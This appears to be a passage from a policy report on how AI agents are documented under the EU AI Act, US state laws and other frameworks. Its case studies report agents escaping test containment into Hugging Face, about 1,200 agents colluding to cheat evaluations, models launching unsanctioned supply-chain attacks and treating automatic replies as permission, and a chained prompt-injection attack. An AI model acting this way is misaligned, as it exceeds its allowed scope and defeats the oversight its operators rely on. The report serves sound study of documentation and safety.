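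Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. For example, a company that forbids recruitment in its terms but demonstrates its agent sorting CVs would have a high-risk system. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *AI Act Update*.

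This closes a loophole, since otherwise the makers with the vaguest descriptions would have the lightest duties. But it also means that the expense agent, whose maker describes it narrowly, needs no file, while a general agent that can do the same job and many others may need a file covering all of them. The maker of a general agent can most easily avoid this by clearly excluding recruitment, credit scoring and other high-risk uses in all its materials, including advertisements. The exclusion doesn't make the agent any less capable of those uses, and the Act requires providers to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse only once a system is high-risk.

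Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also covers complex or interconnected systems. If several agents share the steps of one high-risk decision, their maker can't avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that no single agent makes the decision. The text is still a draft, and even the final version won't bind courts.

### Who is the provider?

The software firm sells the expense agent under its own name, so it is the system's provider. The model company is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties under Article 53. The employer is the deployer.

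It is harder to say what role the finance company, which runs the `submit_claim` server, has under the Act. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party that supplies tools or components for the system, setting out the information and technical access that the provider needs. That agreement could include a notice period for changes to `submit_claim`. But the article seems to be written for suppliers that know they are suppliers. If the employer buys the agent and then connects the finance server to it, the software firm may never have dealt with the finance company, and MCP doesn't require them to.

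The draft guidelines also list three ways for someone else to take on the provider's duties: putting their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turned the expense agent into a tool for ranking staff would be doing the third. It would then have to produce a technical file, including the test logs and design choices, for a system it hadn't built.

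Under Article 25, the original provider must help in that case unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The software firm therefore has good reason to say so, because this keeps its own product out of the high-risk class and frees it from handing over its documentation if a customer ignores the restriction. The customer would then have a duty it probably couldn't fulfil, which may be what the drafters intended.

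A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. Adjusting the model is less likely to create new duties, since fine-tuning a general-purpose model doesn't automatically make a company the provider of a new one, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company can be a deployer even if it has no access to the system's settings, because the Commission's November guidelines on telling people about AI define a deployer by its responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it uses it. That responsibility "does not necessarily require technical control", as quoted in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

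The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. For agents, these may matter more than the guidelines on what is high-risk.

### Is a new tool a substantial modification?

The Act's definition can be written as a test with two parts:

substantial modification = a change after release that the first assessment did not plan for, and which either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose

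For a high-risk system, the consequence can be a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that its system meets the requirements. Suppose again that the expense agent is high-risk. The likely answers below are an interpretation, since the Act gives no examples for agents.

| Change | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|
| A tool that looks up exchange rates | Probably not, if the amounts stay as accurate as before |
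| A tool that changes bank details | Probably, unless the provider planned and tested for it |
| A new model under the old name | Possibly, since accuracy and resistance to attack may both change |
| The finance company rewords `submit_claim` | Unclear, because the effect qualifies but the tool may not be part of the system |
| The agent saves a wrong cost centre in its memory | Probably not, if the file describes how memory works |
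| The employer uses it to rank staff | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

Providers can keep many changes out of this category by planning for them. For "pre-determined changes", Annex IV requires the provider to describe their effect on performance, explain how the system will stay compliant and include test reports. A provider couldn't do that for "the agent may connect to any MCP server", because nobody can test every server. It could do it for a rule, such as that every tool that writes, sends or pays must go through a gateway that waits for a person's approval. The tests would then cover the gateway, which works the same way whatever the tool is. These documentation requirements give providers of high-risk agents a strong incentive to build them this way.

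*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more pessimistic. It identifies drift in an agent's behaviour as the hard case, because the Act distinguishes adaptation that the provider anticipated from substantial modification, and agents blur that distinction. It concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements". Configuration records would make much of the drift traceable, but they would not capture changes the model company makes without announcing them, so the conclusion probably holds for some agents that companies already sell.

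The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market on the day the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 reports that this is assessed by type and model. An agent released in November 2027 would need no file at first. Its maker might then rewrite the prompt every week without any single rewrite being significant, and the Act has no rule for adding the changes up.

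### What the Commission has said about agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act already covers agents, though it acknowledges that "agent" has no legal definition and that people use the word for different things. An agent normally contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both general-purpose models and AI systems apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help determine whether it poses systemic risk, and providers of models that do must consider agentic use in their risk management. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary", and the AI Office has put out a tender for help with testing agents' safety and security.

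The Commission and *AI Agents Under EU Law* disagree less than they appear to, because the paper's complaint is about compliance, and rules can apply to an agent that can't comply with them. They do differ on what a provider should do first. The official route starts by classifying the system, while the paper recommends starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The paper's order seems better for an agent, because a provider who skips the list can't know whether the agent is doing something covered by Annex III. For the expense agent, the list would include `change_bank_account`.

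The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Office can fine a company for false or misleading answers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

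Two of the EU AI Office's information requests followed incidents with agents. OpenAI's agent had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Length was evidently not the problem, since both companies publish some of the longest system cards in the industry.

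*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely argument that it doesn't is that most of its duties begin when a company puts a model or system on the market, and these agents were being tested. If that argument succeeds, companies would have the fewest documentation duties for the agents with the weakest safeguards.

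Supervision is also divided. The AI Office supervises systems whose maker also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT Agent, and national authorities supervise the rest. If the expense agent were high-risk, a national authority would read the software firm's file, while the model's provider would keep the model's file until someone requested it.

### Public reports in the United States

American states have taken a different approach and require publication. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a new or substantially modified one, a developer must publish a report with:

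- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date, the languages and the types of output
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. A developer can put the report in a system card.

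None of the items in the report is about an agent's tools, permissions or approvals. The law covers agents through its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that carries out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human supervision, or that escapes its developer's control. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack is the kind of behaviour the law is meant to cover, but it did not reach that scale, and a stolen mailbox is far below it.

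A new report is also required only when a developer releases a new or modified frontier model. If OpenAI gives an old model a cloud computer and a text-messaging account, as it did with dots, the most natural reading is that it has released no such model and owes no new report. Under the EU's definition, the same change could count as a modification, because that definition covers changes to the system.

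New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 also requires public reports from large developers. Laws of this type don't cover a small software firm that sells an expense agent, or the employer that uses it.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore addressed agents more directly than either. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, a company should assess and limit the risks before it deploys an agent, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place, and prepare the agent's users. The framework has no form to fill in, but a company that followed it would have to write down much of what Annex IV leaves open.

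For the expense agent, the company would decide which tools and data the agent may reach, and whether it can write as well as read. It would identify the actions that can't be reversed and set checkpoints where a person must approve, especially before those actions. It would give the agent its own identity, so that its access could be traced to someone. Before launch, the company would test whole tasks and individual tool calls. It would tell users what the agent can do, what data it can see and whom to contact. The framework covers reversibility separately, which most of the researchers' templates don't. Its weakness is that nobody checks the result, and a company can claim to follow the framework after reading only the summary.

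In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies for information on securing agents, announced a programme on agent standards, and published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. This work bears on the part of an agent's documentation that states whose authority it acts under. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework covers all AI and divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems, is equally general.

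A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the detail that the AI Act omits, and one of its drafts covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows a finished harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The delay in these standards was one reason for the Omnibus, but according to Legal 500 the new dates are fixed, and the high-risk duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

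### One template for everything, or one for agents?

The AI Act's general rules have held up better for agents than they might have. The Act was finished before most companies sold agents, but its definition of an AI system, which mentions autonomy and influence on "physical or virtual environments", easily covers them. A law that required a special file for agents would have to define "agent", which would give companies a reason to argue about whether their products met the definition. Claude Code, for example, might count as an agent with automatic approval on but not in plan mode. Annex IV applies whether or not a system counts as an agent. A provider that sells a credit-scoring model and a credit-scoring agent can also use one procedure for both.

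The argument against general wording is that people answer the questions they are asked. Annex IV documentation could include a list of tools, the agent's credentials and the actions it can't undo, but a provider can complete every item without them. The authority reading the file would have to know enough about agents to notice the omission. Some general wording also becomes outdated. "Changes made by the provider" was a reasonable phrase for software that only its maker updated, but it doesn't cover changes that others make to an agent.

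Mavračić instead objects that the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 define what information must exist but not how to represent it, so people have to check compliance by hand. His Policy Cards link each rule to clauses in all three, including Annex IV of the AI Act. But the links don't show that a card covers a framework fully, because the validation program requires only one reference to each, and a card that cited a single clause of Annex IV would pass.

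The choice is less stark than it looks, because the Commission may amend Annex IV by itself to keep up with technical progress, without reopening the Act. It has the same power over Annexes XI and XII. Four additions would cover most of the gaps for agents:

1. Every action the agent can take through its tools, with whether a person must approve it and whether anyone can reverse it.
2. The accounts and credentials the agent uses, and who granted them.
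3. Changes that other companies make to the tools, and how the provider finds out about them.
4. The approver's identity and decision in the logs (this one belongs in Article 12, so the Commission would have to put it in a standard or guidelines).

A provider whose system has no tools would only have to write "not applicable", which takes a minute. The additions would not help the employee, though, because her expense agent still wouldn't need a file.

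## Which safety-relevant properties does each format record, and which does none record?

The expense agent needs no legal file, but other documents may hold the same facts about it. The table below compares six formats on the twelve properties. Each cell starts with what the format does:

- Required: a valid document of this kind has to include the property.
- Optional: the format has a field for it, which the author can leave empty.
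- Free text: there is no field, but the document's prose is a natural place for it.
- Absent: the format has no place for it.

The rest of the cell shows whether the evidence is declared by the provider, measured in a test or logged run, or attested by an outsider.

| Property | System card | Research agent card | A2A Agent Card | Tool description and annotations | Trace | EU file for high-risk systems |
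|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible party | Free text, declared | Optional, declared | Optional, declared | Absent | Absent | Required, declared |
| 2. Components and versions | Free text, declared | Optional, declared | Required, declared (one version number) | Absent | Optional, measured | Required, declared |
| 3. Possible actions | Free text, declared | Optional, declared | Required, declared (skills only) | Required, declared | Optional, measured | Required, declared (in outline) |
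| 4. Permissions and credentials | Free text, declared | Optional, declared | Absent | Absent | Absent | Free text, declared |
| 5. Confirmation gates | Free text, measured | Optional, declared | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required, declared |
| 6. Containment | Free text, declared | Optional, declared | Absent | Absent | Absent | Free text, declared |
| 7. Stopping and undoing | Free text, measured | Optional, declared (stopping only) | Absent | Optional, declared (undoing, in part) | Absent | Free text, declared |
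| 8. Memory and data access | Free text, declared | Optional, declared | Absent | Free text, declared | Optional, measured | Free text, declared |
| 9. Prompt injection | Free text, measured | Optional, declared | Absent | Absent | Absent | Free text, declared |
| 10. Errors and overreach | Free text, measured and attested | Optional, measured | Absent | Absent | Optional, measured | Required, measured (errors only) |
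| 11. Monitoring and logging | Free text, measured | Optional, declared | Optional, declared | Absent | Required, measured | Required, declared |
| 12. Incidents and limits | Free text, declared | Optional, declared | Absent | Free text, declared | Absent | Required, declared (limits only) |

### The debatable cells

No standard fixes the contents of a system card, so no entry in that column is marked required or optional. A cell is filled if at least one published card has the information, which makes the column look more complete than any single card. Operator's card reports the count of errors, ChatGPT Agent's gives the memory setting and network limits, and GPT-6 Astra's describes tests of monitoring, but no card has all of these. The research column is also a composite of several templates.

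The system-card entry for undoing actions is based on one number, OpenAI's count of the Operator errors that users could have reversed within minutes. Users can't learn from that count how to reverse an error.

Only one cell includes "attested", because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own findings on Astra. Gray Swan, an outside company, also tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI estimates an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table counts that figure as measured because it comes from OpenAI's own card.

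The login methods on an A2A Agent Card limit the client's access to the agent, so they don't record the agent's own permissions. Similarly, a client can use annotations such as `destructiveHint` to decide which tools should require confirmation, but the annotations don't record whether the client has a confirmation gate.

The trace column follows OpenTelemetry, which has no attribute for approvals. AISI's Inspect does log them, so the cell would be "optional, measured" if the column followed Inspect. But developers use Inspect mainly for tests, and the employee's claims go through a live product.

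Seven cells in the last column are marked "required", but those duties haven't begun, and the whole column would be blank for the expense agent.

### What a program can't look up

The rows for permissions, confirmation gates, containment and prompt injection are blank in all three formats that software produces or reads. A booking agent should have these facts before it forwards the employee's ticket. If they are recorded at all, they are in prose written for people, which often describes a model instead of the expense agent.

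The four facts are missing because of what each format describes. An A2A Agent Card describes a service from the outside, and a tool description covers one tool. These facts concern the whole agent, including the settings its customer chose.

The table suggests a simple pattern that mostly holds, with some corrections. System cards report measured behaviour but don't identify the exact configuration. Descriptors identify what to connect to but don't describe how it behaves. Traces show behaviour that outsiders rarely see.

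System cards sometimes come close to recording the configuration that was tested. OpenAI's replay of employees' tasks used the real Codex software and system prompt, so the figures describe one specific setup. But OpenAI published neither the prompt nor a hash of it, so a reader can't tell whether today's Codex still uses that setup.

Descriptors contain some statements about behaviour, such as `readOnlyHint` and the notification support declared in an A2A Agent Card, but these concern the software around the model. No descriptor has a field for how often the model picks the wrong tool or enters the wrong amount.

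Traces are rarely public, but an outsider can read them on the company's premises and publish conclusions, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in. That incident is also the hardest test of the table.

### Gaps between the formats

The rows for credentials and undoing are weak partly because the provider often doesn't have the information. The employee logs in to the finance website herself, and the finance company decides whether she can withdraw a claim and until when. The software firm that writes the card may not know what her login permits or what the withdrawal rules are. The people Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted each decision stored with the permissions active at the time, which would show what access the agent had in past runs, but none of the six formats has a standard place for those permissions.

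Two other gaps don't appear in the table because they aren't on the list of twelve properties. One is the combined effect of several parts. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI then combined them with an attack on the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other sites where she had logged in.

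Documenting each part separately would have missed this, because each weakness looked harmless alone. A developer can't test every combination either, since an agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three. But a developer can run a cruder check, such as flagging any agent that meets Willison's three conditions for data theft. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees asked for dependency graphs, which map the tools and agents that each agent can reach, directly or through others. Such a graph would show that the expense agent can reach both the mailbox and the outside world, though not what it would do with them.

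The other gap is how an agent behaves towards other agents it happens to meet. OpenAI has begun to measure this by giving its models a browsing task in which they could find a message board with instructions to act improperly, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. It also notes that its measurements don't cover contact between agents working for the same user in the same Codex software, although it had seen such contact in internal testing.

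An A2A Agent Card helps agents find each other deliberately, but it has no field for how an agent handles a message that nobody asked it to read.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Sol also took part.

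METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, they reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

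| Fact that mattered | Where a document could have held it beforehand |
|---|---|
| The main model was an unreleased prototype | Internal records only |
| It ran with reduced safeguards | The settings of the test |
| The isolation had holes | A containment field, which would probably have been wrong |
| Separate agents worked together | Traces, if somebody read many of them side by side |
| Similar behaviour had appeared weeks earlier | Internal logs |

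No public format would have covered the main model, because nearly all of them apply only from release. Staufer and colleagues include only publicly available products and expressly exclude company-internal ones. An A2A Agent Card has no purpose for an agent that nobody outside the company is meant to contact. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law clearly requires a document on a particular agent of this kind. The AI Act may not cover agents under test, and California's law covers a company's general approach to internal use.

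Sol was public and had a system card, but the card described Sol as a released model. For this purpose, the agents in the tests were a different system. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging from tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it gives no figures. If OpenAI is right, even a perfect card for the product would have described a safer agent than the one that broke out.

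The containment row is harder to fill in reliably, because a declared entry is weak evidence unless somebody has tried to break out. Before July, an honest entry for these agents would have been something like "isolated from the internet", because their operators believed it. Other testers made similar mistakes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left a test environment for Anthropic's models connected to the open internet, and the models got into three organisations' systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, a network error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

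Traces held the most useful evidence, but OpenTelemetry's format would not have made the coordination obvious. Agents that OpenAI had started separately would each have had a separate, unlinked tree of spans. An investigator looking at one tree might have seen an agent reading and writing files.

Axios reports that OpenAI's investigation found warning signs from earlier weeks, and evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. So some of the information existed inside the company before the attack, but nobody acted on it in time.

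OpenAI has since begun to describe its internal use of its models. A section of the Astra card covers encryption of the model's files, monitoring of every run that uses tools, staff who can stop a run, and alignment tests that a model must pass before wider internal use. The section is a kind of system card for unreleased agents, but OpenAI reports this information itself and published it on the day of the public launch, after much of the internal use it describes.

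### 12% in the card, 29% in the institute's report

Astra had a long public card and an outside tester, so AISI's finding is a fairer test of documentation. The card of 3 September included AISI's early result that the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs (12%). In AISI's full report of 28 September, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that the pre-release model reached the most serious stage in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios.

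The most serious stage was an attempt to get malicious code into other people's software that was unrelated to the exercise. The count includes attempts that the simulated owner of the software rejected, although Help Net Security describes these runs as completed attacks. No real system was involved, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

Both percentages come from about 500 runs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Souly and colleagues made the simulation more realistic after early tests, which may explain much of the difference. The two documents may also count slightly different things. OpenAI revised its card the day after AISI's report and kept the figure of 60 out of 499.

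The results for clearer instructions are easier to reconcile. In the card, explicitly ruling out internet access cut the attacks to 2 of 500 runs. AISI ran its comparison only on the ten scenarios, out of 100, that had most often provoked the behaviour. In those, a sentence excluding everything not listed as in scope cut the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If the other 90 scenarios produced no attacks, the overall rate would be about 4 in 500.

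OpenAI and AISI differ more on how Astra compares with earlier models. At the top of the card, OpenAI says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models a very hard task and a way to cheat by attacking a planted piece of the test's own infrastructure. Without safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But in AISI's test, Astra attacked several times as often as Sol.

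Both results can be true because the two tests tempted the model differently. The forbidden target was part of the test environment in OpenAI's test, while in AISI's it was on what looked like the public internet. A table cell marked "measured" may therefore contain two good measurements that point in opposite directions. The card includes OpenAI's own comparison, but it gives AISI's findings without any figures for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version published the same day, repeats the claim about scope and leaves out AISI's finding.

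A weakness of AISI's result is that Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its surroundings were real, which Souly and colleagues believe may have driven some of the attacks. The result matters less if the model attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. However, OpenAI's card mentions earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly decided that something real was simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. AISI also encountered such an agent. Its list of publications includes a report on an incident in which agents under test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and a later post on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done so.

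AISI's report also adds to the card's account of Astra's requests for permission, which is relevant to the confirmation gates row. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra treated an automatic reply as permission in 44% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A card saying that Astra "often asks before risky actions" would have been accurate but would have misled anyone planning to leave it unattended. If the expense agent runs at night and its software answers every question with a standard reply, the agent may take that reply as permission and act without the employee's approval.

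AISI has since tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network. The test measured whether models could break in, not whether they would stay within bounds, so it can't show whether the behaviour has stopped.

### Would more fields only mean more paperwork?

One could conclude from these cases that documentation doesn't matter. OpenAI's cards are long, but its agents still broke out, and the company missed the warning signs it had. AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour, yet its own agents got out of hand in an exercise of 122 runs with seven models. On this view, a longer template would give companies more boxes to fill with careful-sounding sentences and take up the time of people who could be reading logs.

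The evidence about readers partly supports this. Many model cards on Hugging Face are so short that their developers probably treat them as a formality. Nearly all the open-source clients and toolkits that Yao and colleagues examined ignore the label for destructive tools. Elsayed and Jones surveyed executives and found strong demand for audit trails, but didn't ask whether the executives had ever opened one or changed a decision because of one.

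Specialists do use some documents. Souly and colleagues built their test from published accounts of earlier incidents and found a weakness that OpenAI's own tests of scope had missed. OpenAI designed its test of planted targets after studying the Hugging Face attack. When AISI reported in December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardened network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions after reading their disclosures.

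All of these readers had the time and the duty to read, and most were reading reports of tests or incidents rather than filled-in templates. The best evidence for the use of a fixed format comes from Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which a model picked servers with rewritten tool descriptions far more often than chance would predict. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on people, for example by giving half of a group of buyers a completed agent card and checking whether they chose or configured their agents differently. No study measures whether any of these documents has prevented an accident.

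So the case for a new field depends on what someone would do with it. For example, OpenAI runs alignment tests before internal use, and a model that fails them doesn't go to staff. The group that reviews new MCP annotations similarly asks whether any client would behave differently because of the annotation.

Readers could act on several of the missing facts. With a list of the accounts the expense agent can use, the IT department could close the ones it doesn't need. If each action were marked as reversible or irreversible, the agent's software could interrupt the employee only before the irreversible ones. Someone with a record of which other agents it has exchanged messages with could notice a contact that nobody set up. A paragraph on the provider's commitment to responsible AI would not help, because no reader could act on it.
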